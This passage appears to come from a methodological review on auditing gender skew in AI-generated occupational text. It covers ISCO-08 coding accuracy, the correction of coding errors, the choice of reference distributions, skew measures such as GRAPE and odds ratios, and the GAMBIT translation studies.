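Accuracy depends heavily on the number of categories. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025), a study of Chinese listed companies, sorted job titles into five broad groups inspired by ISCO-08 and got 492 of 500 right. No system in the table is nearly that accurate at assigning four-digit codes.

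| Study | Text | Classification and detail | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* | 500 job titles | Five groups inspired by ISCO-08 | 98.4% |
| Langezaal and colleagues | 36,062 job descriptions from East Asia | ISCO-88, one digit | 70.7% |
| Langezaal and colleagues | The same descriptions | ISCO-88, four digits | 42.6% |
| Rossow and colleagues | 1,000 survey answers from Zambia | ISCO-08, four digits | 60–63% |
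| Li and colleagues | 100 US job advertisements | ISCO-08, four digits | 23–43%, depending on settings |

The Zambian figure is the most relevant to ISCO-08. Langezaal and colleagues tested their system on the previous version, ISCO-88, which has 390 unit groups and arranges managers differently. Coders had originally assigned codes from a Chinese-language national classification, and the test used those codes converted to ISCO-88 and the descriptions translated into English. Some of the system's apparent errors may come from the conversion or translation. The system ran on a small model that fits on an ordinary computer, because health data often can't leave the institution that holds them. An audit of AI text has no such constraint and can use a stronger model.

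Human coders often disagree too. Coders at different centres agreed on only 51% to 56% of the four-digit codes in the East Asian data, though three older tools that use only the job title did worse, at 18% to 26%. In Zambia, the interviewers who normally assign the codes matched the experts about 51% of the time, roughly 11 points below the language models. The workforce surveys used for comparison in an audit therefore also contain coding errors, and their figures for a small unit group may include many people who belong in other groups.

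Accuracy varied widely between occupations. Langezaal and colleagues' system coded 69.8% of professionals correctly at four digits, but only 13.6% of managers. It was right about primary school teachers 95% of the time and chief executives 2% of the time. It usually coded chief executives as managers of small businesses, because ISCO-88 separates the two by the size of the company, which the descriptions rarely mention. The system did no better with bookkeepers. It coded more than half of them as clerks and a fifth as accountants, which moved them into different major groups, so reporting only one digit would not fix the error.

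Li and colleagues found some evidence that AI text is easier to code than human text. Every method they tried did better on job advertisements written by GPT-4 than on real ones. But GPT-4 wrote each advertisement from an occupation in ESCO, the European extension of ISCO-08, so these advertisements may follow the official descriptions more closely than a short story would. I expect the methods to do worse in an audit of stories.

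### When the coder reacts to gender

German usually has a masculine and a feminine title for the same job, such as *Autor* and *Autorin* for an author. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) tested whether embeddings treat the two forms alike.

The researchers took 39 pairs of job titles from a 2019 telephone survey in Germany, in which professional coders had already coded the answers. Five embedding models compared each of the 78 titles with the 1,286 categories of the German national classification, KldB 2010, and returned the five most similar. The researchers repeated this with seven versions of the reference text, which used the official descriptions, task lists and example titles alone and in every combination.

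Depending on the model and the reference text, 54% to 82% of the pairs received different top-five lists. For *Autor* and *Autorin*, the first suggestion was the same, but three of the five differed. The masculine list included composer and publishing manager, while the feminine one included editor and notary.

A different list does less harm if it still includes the correct code. OpenAI's model included the correct code most often, for 62% of titles on average. It did better on feminine titles with five of the seven reference texts, by as much as 18 percentage points (72% against 54%). IBM's model averaged 51% and was mostly balanced, although with one reference text it did better on masculine titles (64% against 49%). The other three models, from Alibaba, Google and the MiniLM family, included the correct code about half the time, with gaps below 10 points that sometimes favoured masculine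 titles and sometimes feminine ones. Adding more reference text did not reliably shrink the gaps.

The finding that the lists differ is convincing, but the measure is strict, because it counts two lists as different even if only the fifth entry changes. The researchers also didn't test harmless edits, such as changing the capitalization, for comparison, so part of the 54% to 82% may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. The accuracy gaps are weaker evidence. The 18-point gap is the largest among 35 combinations of model and reference text, and with 39 pairs it amounts to seven titles. The two forms also came from different respondents, whose correct codes may not always have matched. The study tests only the shortlist, and a language model that chooses from it might correct some of the errors or add more.

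*Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers that last step, though its summary doesn't single out gender. In 119 experiments on German survey data, rewording the categories changed the accuracy of the final code by 11 to 21 points. How respondents described their work mattered more than any choice of model or design. An audit has an advantage here because the researcher can ask the model to include a sentence on what each character does at work.

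A coder that reacts to gendered titles can create a skew that isn't in the text. Suppose a model writes about 100 male and 100 female authors, and the coder files 20 of the women under editors. The results then show 100 male and 80 female authors, and 20 editors, all women. The same fault can also hide a real skew. If the model writes about 60 male and 40 female authors and the coder misfiles 20 of the men, the results show 40 authors of each sex.

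To keep gender from affecting the code, the researcher first converts every job title to the same form and removes names and pronouns, recording gender in a separate column. The researcher can test for an effect by coding a sample twice, once in each gendered form, and counting how often the code changes. If a harmless edit, such as capitalizing a letter, changes the code just as often, the changes are due more to unstable coding than to gender.

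### Converting US codes with a crosswalk

Audits that start from US occupation codes, or compare AI output with US workforce figures, need a crosswalk to ISCO-08. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) documents one in unusual detail. Its index estimates how much of each occupation's work people could hand over to AI agents, using ratings of tasks in O*NET, the US occupational database. The crosswalk converts these ratings to ISCO-08 so that they can be combined with employment figures from 146 countries.

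The crosswalk links 839 codes from the 2010 version of the US classification to all 436 unit groups. Of these codes, 683 match one group, 102 match two, 30 match three and 24 match between four and 17. When a code matches *k* groups, each group receives 1/*k* of the code's weight.

Four newer US occupations had no entry: penetration testers, information security engineers, digital forensics analysts and blockchain engineers. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño assigned them by hand to the US residual category for computer occupations, which splits their weight equally between 2519 and 2529. This split is debatable for the security jobs. Most penetration testers probably belong in 2529 with other computer security specialists, but half their weight goes to 2519, the residual group for software.

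Equal splitting assumes that the workers under a US code are spread evenly over the matching groups. An audit that uses the crosswalk for demographic figures also assumes that the share of women among those workers is the same in each group. Suppose a US code covers 90,000 workers, 30% of them women, and maps to groups A and B. Of these workers, 80,000 actually belong in A, where 25% are women, and 10,000 in B, where 70% are. Equal splitting assigns 45,000 to each group, and the audit treats 30% of each as women. If no other US code maps to B, a model that portrays B accurately will seem to over-represent women by 40 percentage points.

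Real employment counts for the matching groups would improve the weights, but the researcher still wouldn't know how the share of women differs between A and B. It is often better to use a broader level of ISCO-08. Groups 2519 and 2529 both belong to sub-major group 25, so at two digits it doesn't matter how the crosswalk divides workers between them. When many US codes map to one ISCO-08 group, the researcher should add up the numbers of women and men across those codes, because averaging the percentages would give a tiny occupation as much influence as a large one.

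### What coding errors do to a measured share

Random coding errors usually don't cancel out, because a common category has more jobs that can be miscoded into other categories than a rare one does.

Suppose 10% of the roles in a set of 1,000 stories are truly manual, and the coder errs 17% of the time in both directions. (That means 83% agreement, the same rate as in a check by Bian and colleagues in their study of which occupations models choose.) The coder recognises 83 of the 100 manual roles. It also labels 17% of the other 900 as manual, which is 153 roles:

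| | Coded manual | Coded other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly manual | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Truly other | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 236 | 764 | 1,000 |

The measured share of manual workers in the text is 23.6%, more than twice the true share. If manual workers made up 24% of the real workforce, the audit would show almost no skew, even though the model writes about them less than half as often as it should.

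With a table like this from a hand-checked sample, the researcher can work backwards. Let *m* be the measured share, *s* the share of manual roles that the coder recognises, and *f* the share of other roles that it wrongly calls manual. If *p* is the true share, then *m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here that is (23.6 − 17) / (83 − 17), or 10%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of *s* and *f*. A check of 200 random roles would include about 180 that aren't manual, so the estimate of *f* could easily be off by three points. The corrected share falls from 13.9% to 5.7% as *f* rises from 14% to 20%. Both results are much closer to the truth than 23.6%, but the range is too wide to detect small differences.

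An overall agreement rate can't replace the table. In this example, a coder that labels every role "other" agrees with the truth 90% of the time but finds no manual workers. Another coder could miss 85 of the 100 manual roles and wrongly add 85 others. It would agree with the truth 83% of the time and get the share of manual roles exactly right, but 85 of the 100 people it counted as manual workers would be something else, so any figure for their gender would be nearly useless.

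Rossow and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to recode the jobs of 7,701 workers in a Zambian survey. The model's codes differed systematically from the interviewers' codes in all ten major groups. The share of workers in service occupations rose from 27.7% to 32.8%, whereas errors that cancel out would have left it about the same.

A researcher auditing gender needs separate error tables for men and women. Suppose a model writes about 500 men and 500 women, and 10% of each group are manual workers. If the coder confuses manual and non-manual jobs 17% of the time for men but 5% for women, it labels 118 men and 70 women as manual workers. Men then appear to hold 63% of the manual jobs, although the model gave them half.

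Such a table needs 100 cells for the ten major groups and 190,096 for the 436 unit groups, so a hand check can realistically support a correction only for broad groups or for a few occupations of special interest. Choosing the sample by assigned code helps with rare occupations. In the example, 35% of the roles coded manual are truly manual, as are 2% of those coded other. A researcher can estimate these percentages from separate samples and apply them to the full counts of 236 and 764 to get about 100 manual roles again.

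## Measuring skew: what to compare the output with, and how

After coding a set of texts, a researcher can count how many of the engineers in them are women. To measure skew, the researcher must also choose a reference distribution and a formula for the difference between it and the output, and either choice can change the finding.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, measured how strongly several Llama and Qwen language models associate professions with men and women. The models had almost no bias relative to an even split, but a clear bias relative to US labour statistics. For one small Llama model, the average divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.0004 in the first comparison and 0.123 in the second. (The first figure doesn't mean that the model writes about men and women equally often.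 The test used the model's scores for whole sentences, and two sentences that differ by one gendered word tend to get similar scores whatever the job.)

### An even split or the real workforce

The best argument for an even split is that a prompt such as "describe a doctor" doesn't mention gender, so nothing in the request favours men or women. It also needs no data and works for any occupation in any country. A model that produces an even split doesn't pass existing segregation on to its readers. This matters because people who don't see themselves in a professional role are less likely to think they could have that career, according to research cited in *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

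Measuring against an even split can count an accurate description as biased. If 90% of a country's midwives are women, a model that writes 90% of its midwives as women is 40 percentage points from an even split. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, reject the even split for this reason and reserve the word "bias" for output that amplifies existing segregation. An even split is also hard to define for ethnicity, because the target depends on how many groups are listed. It is 25% each with four groups and 20% with five.

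Labour statistics give researchers a factual reference for distinguishing a model that reproduces segregation from one that exaggerates it. But a model that copies a segregated labour market exactly has a skew of zero, even though its readers still see that segregation. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore treat US statistics as a description, not an ideal.

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, proposed using both references. They took lists of occupations, with the share of women in each, from the statistical offices of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They then wrote template sentences in which a person of a stated gender has the job, hid the gendered word, and recorded how probable ten older language models found words such as "she", "the uncle" and "the sisters" in the gap.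 Each model got two scores:

- The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's split between women and men was roughly even, with 45% to 55% of each.
- The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model put in the same class as the official figures: mostly women, mostly men, or balanced.

A higher score is better on both. The base version of BERT, an early Google model, scored 17% on the normative measure and 43% on the descriptive one with US figures. Most of the models did much better on the descriptive measure, but a model can get part of that score without telling jobs apart. The large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 0% on the normative measure and 35% on the descriptive one with UK figures. It treated no occupation as balanced and got none of the mostly male ones right, so it must have classed all of those as mostly female.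 A model that called every job mostly female would score about as well, because about a third of the occupations on the UK list are mostly female.

The right reference depends partly on what the user wants. The statistics are the right reference when someone asks who works as a nurse, but they are irrelevant when someone asks which of two equally qualified nurses to hire, where the model should treat the two alike. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presents a benchmark for distinguishing between describing likely outcomes and recommending actions, and reports that six language models differ substantially in how well they do this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) has four descriptive benchmarks and four normative ones, and notes that the descriptive ones are hard to dispute, while people may reasonably want different values in the normative ones.

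A story about a nurse falls somewhere between a statistical claim and a decision about a real person, so an audit of stories should probably report the skew from both references.

### Which country's workforce

A researcher who chooses labour statistics still has to choose which country's to use. Hungarian has one pronoun, *ő*, for both "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to pick one. In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences of the form "he/she is a doctor" for 742 occupations. The system could have learned its associations from texts in either language, so they compared the results with both the Hungarian census and US labour statistics. The two countries use different lists of occupations, so they matched the lists through ISCO.

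Farkas and Németh counted a pronoun as wrong if most workers in the occupation were of the other gender. By that standard, Google Translate was wrong for 35% of occupations when compared with Hungarian workforce figures and 44% when compared with US ones. In both comparisons, over 70% of the errors were "he" for an occupation with more women than men. The nine-point difference may not be entirely due to differences between the countries, because Farkas and Németh had usable figures for 485 Hungarian categories but only 239 American ones.

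*Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence for using national figures. It tests whether language systems' pronoun mistakes in Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese are related to the share of women in each occupation. In several tests, the relationship was stronger with national statistics than with US ones. For translation into Swedish, the correlation was −0.31 with Swedish figures and −0.14 with US figures, but for another Swedish task the correlations were almost the same (−0.36 and −0.34).

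The case for using national figures is stronger for particular occupations. In statistics collected by González and colleagues, 57% of painters in Russia are women, compared with about 6% in the United States. A model that writes half of its painters as women is 7 points below the Russian figure and about 44 points above the American one.

There is a case for using global estimates when the prompt doesn't mention a country, because people use the same models all over the world and it seems arbitrary to judge an English story about an unnamed place by US figures. But a global share may not describe any actual country. An average of the Russian and American figures for painters, for example, would be wrong for both countries. A global figure also requires data from the countries with the most workers, and González and colleagues found reliable Chinese figures for only 10 of their 60 occupations.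 The ILO's modelled series fills such gaps with estimates, but these are more useful for broad groups than for single occupations such as painters.

If the prompt or story is set in a particular country, that country's statistics are the better choice. If not, the researcher can report the skew against statistics from two or three countries and see whether its direction changes.

### What people believe about a job

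A fourth possible reference is public belief about who does a job. Models learn from texts, which reflect what people believe as well as what is true. With a survey of these beliefs, a researcher can check whether the output is closer to them or to the facts.

Farkas and Németh commissioned such a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, in which 200 people rated each of 100 occupations on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. Google Translate's pronoun conflicted with the survey for 20% of the occupations and with Hungarian labour statistics for 30%. Its pronouns were therefore closer to people's beliefs about the occupations than to the actual workforce, which Farkas and Németh find plausible because beliefs change more slowly than the workforce does.

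A model can match people's beliefs perfectly by repeating a stereotype, which is a weakness of using beliefs as the target. Only 20% of the respondents based their answers on the proportion of men and women in the occupation. Many thought of the physical abilities the work requires.

Beliefs are more useful where statistics are poor or missing. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 12 occupations and 10 household tasks. They matched the occupation titles to ISCO where possible. The answers differed considerably between countries. For example, respondents in the United States saw secretaries as mostly women, while those in India saw them as mostly men.

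Kazemi and colleagues compared the answers with labour statistics where they could. The correlation was 0.95 in the United States. In India it was only 0.42 overall, but 0.89 for five formal-sector occupations, including doctor and teacher. The researchers suggest that official surveys miss much of women's informal work, in which case the respondents' beliefs about those jobs may be more accurate than the statistics. But the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, so the respondents were probably younger, more urban and more educated than the population, and may know little about informal work. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

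Survey scales also don't measure percentages. Kazemi and colleagues convert "most often done by men" to 75% men, which they acknowledge is an assumption. In the Hungarian survey, carpenters have a masculinity score of 98%, but this doesn't mean respondents think 98% of carpenters are men. It is safer to check whether the model and the public rank occupations in the same order than to subtract one score from the other.

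### Three measures of the difference

Suppose women are 10% of the workers in an occupation and 30% of the workers in a model's texts about it. Let *p* be women's share in the output and *r* their share in the reference distribution.

The **percentage-point gap** is *p* − *r*. Here it is +20 for women and −20 for men. It is easy to understand, and with two groups the gaps are always equal and opposite. But it does not reflect the group's original size. A fall from 50% to 41% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both nine points, although the second removes nine-tenths of the group. Van der Linden and colleagues make a similar point about their audit, in which Black workers have a smaller gap than White workers but lose a much larger part of their real share.

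**GRAPE** (Gender Ratio Probabilities) divides the gap by the reference share:

GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAPE for the GAMBIT translation experiments. Zero means that the output matches the reference, +1 means that a gender appears twice as often as expected, and −1 means that it never appears. In the example, GRAPE is (30 − 10) / 10 = +2.0 for women and (70 − 90) / 90 = −0.22 for men. The values differ so much because the same 20-point change triples the women's share but reduces the men's by less than a quarter.

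The asymmetry disappears when the reference is an even split, because *r* is 50% for both genders. When the reference is labour statistics, the asymmetry can distort an average over occupations. Suppose that the same model also writes 70% of the workers in a second occupation as women, when the real share is 90%. The two gaps, +20 and −20, cancel out. But GRAPE for women is +2.0 in the first occupation and −0.22 in the second, an average of +0.89. For men it is −0.22 and +2.0, which also average +0.89, so the model seems to over-represent both genders.

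GRAPE also magnifies errors in a small reference share. If 10% of the workers in the output are women, GRAPE is +4.0 with a reference share of 2% and +1.5 with a reference share of 4%. A labour force survey may not be precise enough to distinguish 2% from 4%.

Farkas and Németh's score has a similar problem. They reason that a translator that always gives the same pronoun for an occupation can't match a 60:40 split, so it is fairer to compare it with the best translator that also uses only one pronoun. If 60% of the workers are women, "she" fails to represent 40% of them and "he" fails to represent 60%. The score for "he" is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, meaning 50% more error than necessary. The denominator is the smaller gender's share of the jobs, so the score can become very large in a very segregated occupation. The highest score they report is 173, which by their formula must come from an occupation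 where one gender has only about 0.6% of the jobs.

The **odds ratio** compares odds instead of shares. The odds of a worker being a woman are the share of women divided by the share of men, and the odds ratio is the odds in the output divided by the odds in the reference:

Odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

An odds ratio of 1 means no skew. In the example, the odds for women are 30/70 = 0.429 in the output and 10/90 = 0.111 in the reference, so the odds ratio is 3.86. For men it is 1/3.86, or 0.26.

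An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of a worker being a woman are three times as high in the output as in the reference, which is easy to misread as three times as many women. If women make up 40% of the reference, the odds are 40/60 = 0.667. Tripling them gives 2, or two women for every man, so the share of women in the output is 66.7%. The same odds ratio turns a share of 10% into 25%, and 90% into 96.4%.

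The table shows how the three measures treat a gap of 20 points at different starting points.

| Women in reference | Women in output | Gap for women | GRAPE for women | GRAPE for men | Odds ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | +20 points | +2.00 | −0.22 | 3.86 |
| 40% | 60% | +20 points | +0.50 | −0.33 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 90% | +20 points | +0.29 | −0.67 | 3.86 |

The odds ratio is the same in the first and last rows because raising a minority's share from 10% to 30% and cutting it from 30% to 10% are the same change in opposite directions.

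An odds ratio can use a reference other than the workforce. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports odds ratios that compare a model's later training stages with its earliest one, so a high ratio there doesn't measure how far the model's output is from labour statistics.

The odds ratio also fails when all the workers in the output are women, because the share of men is then zero and the odds are infinite. This happens often, since many models give every worker in an occupation the same gender. A common fix is to add half a case to each count, but the result then depends heavily on the number of texts. If all the texts are about women, the odds are 20.5/0.5 = 41 with 20 texts and 2,001 with 1,000.

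For most audits, the percentage-point gap is the best main measure. If the researcher also publishes both shares and the number of texts for each occupation, readers can calculate the other two measures.

### How the level of ISCO-08 changes the answer

Combining doctors and nurses in one group hides the difference between them. A broad group can also make two opposite skews cancel out. Suppose that a model writes 500 texts about engineers and 500 about nurses, in a country where 80% of engineers and 10% of nurses are men:

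| | Texts | Men, at the real shares | Men, in the model's texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 500 | 400 (80%) | 450 (90%) | +10 points |
| Nurses | 500 | 50 (10%) | 0 (0%) | −10 points |
| Combined | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 450 (45%) | 0 points |

The model exaggerates the segregation of both occupations, but the combined share of men is exactly right. In ISCO-08, engineers belong to sub-major group 21 and nurses to 22, so an audit at the two-digit level can find the skew. At the one-digit level, both are professionals, so the skew disappears. A different measure wouldn't help, because for the combined group GRAPE is 0 and the odds ratio is 1. With this risk in mind, Farkas and Németh tried not to make the fields too broad when they sorted their occupations into 18 fields of work.

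Averaging the two gaps gives zero as well. The researcher can instead ignore the signs and average the sizes, which gives 10 points here. This method needs plenty of texts, because random variation no longer cancels out. If a model writes about men at exactly the right rate, 80%, but the researcher collects only 20 texts per occupation, the average gap will be about seven points by chance alone. With 500 texts, it will be between one and two points. An audit that reports the average size of the gaps should therefore also report the average that a perfectly accurate model would get with the same number of texts.

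Van der Linden and colleagues separate two kinds of skew. A *shift* means that a model over-represents a group across occupations in general, and *exaggeration* means that it portrays segregated occupations as more segregated than they are. They compare the model's share with the real share for each occupation and fit a curve through the points. The height of the curve at a typical occupation measures the shift. Its slope measures the exaggeration, which is present when the slope is above 1. They fit the curve to log odds, but a straight line is enough to show the idea. In the example, the real share of men rises by 70 points from nurses to engineers and the model's share rises by 90, so the slope is 90/70, or about 1.3.

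The combined figure also depends on the mix of occupations. Suppose the country has 300 engineers for every 700 nurses. Men then make up 31% of the two groups together. A model that gives the right share of men in each occupation, but writes equal numbers of texts about both, will produce 45% men and appear to over-represent them by 14 points. To avoid this, the researcher can weight each occupation's result by its number of workers before combining the results.

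### Where the labour figures run out

These problems are reasons to measure skew at the most detailed level, but the reference data are often too thin for that. Suppose that a unit group has 20,000 workers and a survey interviews one worker in 500. The sample will include only about 40 of them. If 30% of those 40 are women, the margin of error is roughly 14 points, so the real share could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. An audit could not detect a 10-point skew, however many texts the model writes.

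Statistical offices often withhold figures for small occupations. Farkas and Németh used US tables that omit the shares of women and men for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, and they had no data on military occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues limited their audit to occupations above the same threshold. As a result, audits that use these tables cover common occupations much better than rare ones.

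Auditors can also use a broader group as the reference, but its figure may be a poor estimate for a single occupation. The figure for all health professionals, for example, may be a poor estimate for surgeons. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues worked from the individual records of the EU Labour Force Survey, but calculated the shares of women and men only for three-digit groups. Gadhia and colleagues used a still broader group, comparing "scientist" with the US figure for all life, physical and social science occupations.

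Some countries have few usable figures at any level. González and colleagues found reliable statistics for 51 of their 60 occupations in Denmark, 50 in Sweden, 38 in Russia and 10 in China. The Chinese figures came from the 2000 census, so they were already 20 years old. Kazemi and colleagues found no comparable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria.

Labour statistics also usually have only two categories for sex, while a model may write about a non-binary character or not mention gender. The researcher has to decide what to do with those texts. If 40 of 100 texts are about women, 40 are about men and 20 are unclear, women are 50% of the workers with a stated gender but 40% of all workers. GRAPE covers only masculine and feminine forms, so an audit that uses it should report the share of unclear cases separately. Otherwise, a model that often leaves gender unclear may look the same as one that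 never does.

Race and ethnicity are even harder to compare because definitions differ between countries, so an audit based on US categories may have no equivalent elsewhere. The US categories also overlap. Hispanic origin is separate from race in the official figures, so a White Hispanic worker counts in both groups.

This overlap can create a skew that isn't real. Imagine 100 workers, of whom 50 are White and not Hispanic, 30 are White and Hispanic, and 20 are Black. In the official figures, 80% are White, 30% Hispanic and 20% Black, which adds up to 130%. A model that gives each of these people only one label might produce 50 White, 30 Hispanic and 20 Black workers, and would appear to under-represent White workers by 30 points. Van der Linden and colleagues let models give several labels, but fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one. The overlap may therefore explain part of the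 large White shortfall in their results. They also couldn't check combinations such as Black women, which the tables they used don't include.

Language models are a risky substitute for official figures that are hard to find. For an audit of AI-generated images of 75 professions, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked four language models to find the share of men in each profession, in the United States and worldwide, and took the median of the answers. There were about three answers per profession for the United States and between two and three for the world. The answers varied fairly little, with an average standard deviation of four to five percentage points, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because models that learned from similar texts can repeat the same wrong number. The models may also have the stereotypes that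 the audit is meant to measure.

Men appeared in 93.0% of the images of male-dominated professions. That is 43 points above an even split and, going by the language models' estimates of the real shares, 11.9 points above the US figure and 8.5 points above the global one. Random errors in those estimates would partly cancel out over 25 professions, but if the language models had underestimated the share of men by 10 points throughout, that error would explain most of the US gap and all of the global one. A researcher can use a language model to locate a table, but should take the numbers from the table itself and report its source, year and level of detail.

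## Translation experiments: which gender a system assigns to an occupation

In English, "the doctor arrived" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. In Greek, the article does (*ο γιατρός* for a man, *η γιατρός* for a woman), and in French the noun often changes too, as with *infirmier* and *infirmière* for a nurse. A system that translates into either language usually has to choose a gendered form, even when the English doesn't specify gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues gave Google Translate an English sentence in which six workers enter a bar. In the Greek translation, the doctor, chief executive and plumber were masculine, while the nurse, secretary and cleaner were feminine.

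None of these choices is an error on its own, since the doctor could be a man. A system gives evidence of a skew when it makes the same choice for doctors in text after text. This repetition shows the direction of the preference better than its strength. Translation systems usually output the version they score as most likely, so a slight lean towards *ο γιατρός* can produce it every time.

### How GAMBIT covers the whole classification

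Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built GAMBIT, a set of texts for testing which gender a translation system assigns to an occupation, and used ISCO-08 at every stage. They took the example job titles that ISCO-08 lists under each of its 436 unit groups. For each title, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short story, a news report, a statement, a conversation and a presentation. They instructed the model to name the occupation, mention no other occupation and give no sign of the worker's gender, and linguists checked the results. The set has 9,805 texts, which works out to five for each of 1,961 titles, or about 22 per unit group.

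Because every text starts from a known unit group, the researchers have its ISCO-08 code before translation. This avoids most of the four-digit coding errors that occur in audits of free text. But the texts are artificial, and rare occupations such as village chief count for far more than they would in a sample of workers. The researchers acknowledge that prompt engineers and content creators are missing.

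### How the program finds the job and its gender

Detection takes four steps:

1. Claude lists the job titles stated in the translation and writes a short definition of each.
2. A program checks that each title really appears in the text, allowing for small differences in wording. This removes jobs that Claude has inferred, such as the customer service representative it found in "The supplier complained to the call center".
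3. The program compares each definition with the ISCO-08 description, using embeddings, and discards the title if the two aren't similar enough. This step is meant to catch words like "master" in "She is a master in her craft". It only has to consider the occupation in the English source, which is much easier than choosing among 436 groups.
4. Claude labels the gender of each remaining job as masculine, feminine or not clear.

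To validate the program, the researchers had Claude write 29,415 texts in each language with the gender specified in advance. The program correctly identified both the occupation and the gender in 98.3% of the French texts and 99.5% of the Greek ones. Real translations are probably somewhat harder, since experts had removed the faulty texts from this test.

Even an error rate of 0.5% matters when one gender is rare. Only about 1.5% of Google Translate's gendered Greek translations were feminine. If the program had mislabelled 0.5% of the masculine translations as feminine, about a third of those counted as feminine would be errors, and the real skew towards masculine forms would be slightly larger than the measured one.

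### Results for Greek and French

The first version of the study, from March 2025, tested Google Translate, Claude, and Meta's translation models M2M100 and NLLB. Among translations with a clear gender, masculine forms made up 95% to 98.5% in Greek and 91% to 96% in French. With an even split as the reference, these shares correspond to masculine GRAPE scores of 0.90 to 0.97 for Greek and 0.82 to 0.92 for French. Claude's French translations were the least skewed.

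The format of the text also affected which gender Claude used. For the same occupations, Claude used feminine forms in 14% of its French news reports but only 2% of its French presentations. An audit that used only one kind of prompt could therefore have reported either figure.

The published version, from November 2025, tested two sizes of NLLB and added EuroLLM, an open model for European languages. The table shows how many unit groups each system translated with one gender more than 80% of the time ("one-sided"), and how many it translated with each gender 30% to 70% of the time ("balanced").

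| System | Greek, one-sided | Greek, balanced | French, one-sided | French, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 424 | 5 | 417 | 7 |
| Google Translate | 427 | 5 | 321 | 6 |
| NLLB, smaller model | 413 | 10 | 411 | 15 |
| Claude | 397 | 23 | 387 | 27 |
| EuroLLM | 334 | 47 | 381 | 30 |
| NLLB, larger model | 285 | 93 | 286 | 91 |

Most one-sided groups are masculine. In the March results, Google Translate made only four of the 436 unit groups mostly feminine in Greek, two for midwives and two for nurses. Building structure cleaners were the next most feminine, with an even split. The study doesn't break down its results by major group, but Claude used feminine Greek forms for all midwives and cleaning supervisors and for 80% of secretaries and receptionists, so the exceptions include occupations in major groups 2, 3, 4 and 5.

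Every group on the published list of the most masculine groups has the maximum score, and the groups appear in the order of their ISCO-08 codes. The list is therefore probably just the start of a long tie that also includes many ordinary jobs. It contains legislators, village chiefs, managing directors and finance managers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the systems associate men with power in particular.

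The translations differ most clearly from labour statistics for personal care workers (sub-major group 53). Most of these workers in Greece are women, but Google Translate translated nearly all of them as men, and Claude did so for slightly more than 60%. The translations are also mostly masculine for health professionals (22), business and administration professionals (24), and legal, social and cultural professionals (26), although the Greek workforce in these groups is fairly balanced between women and men.

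Google Translate and Claude always made legislators masculine in Greek, while in the statistics the study used, the share of men among Greek legislators fell from 92.3% in 2014 to 56.2% in 2022. This example is weaker than the study's others because a survey sample includes so few legislators that much of the 36-point fall could be sampling error.

The researchers also tested whether the translations matched the workforce or stereotypes more closely. They measured stereotypes with 1975 ratings of how masculine or feminine people considered 129 occupations, which they matched to ISCO-08 by hand. Across 59 three-digit groups, EuroLLM's share of feminine forms had a correlation of about 0.65 with the real share of women and 0.70 to 0.74 with the stereotype ratings. For Google Translate, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.36 with the real share and 0.39 to 0.42 with the ratings. The correlation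 with stereotypes was higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Farkas and Németh's Hungarian survey found a difference in the same direction, but the gaps here are small, and all twelve comparisons use the same few groups and the same 1975 ratings.

### Whether automatic quality scores prefer masculine forms

Developers often rate translations with a *quality estimation metric*, a program that takes a text and its translation and returns a score. If such a metric gives a higher score when a plumber is translated as a man, developers who choose the best-scoring system will tend to choose one that uses masculine forms more often.

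In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten translation metrics for gender bias. Claude translated each GAMBIT text into eleven languages with grammatical gender, then rewrote each translation, changing only the gender of the occupation. The researchers also made Turkish and Finnish versions of the English source. Removing texts whose masculine and feminine versions were identical in any language left 8,771 for each of the 33 language pairs. Nothing in the source indicates gender, so a fair metric should give both versions nearly the same score.

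All ten metrics scored the two versions differently, and they generally scored the masculine one higher. The strongest masculine preferences were for jobs such as ships' engineers, plumbers and motor mechanics, and the strongest feminine ones were for fashion models, child care workers and midwives. The tenth-largest masculine preference was 15.4% of a metric's range, compared with 0.8% for the tenth-largest feminine preference. For nearly all other occupations, the metrics either scored the masculine version higher or scored the two about equally.

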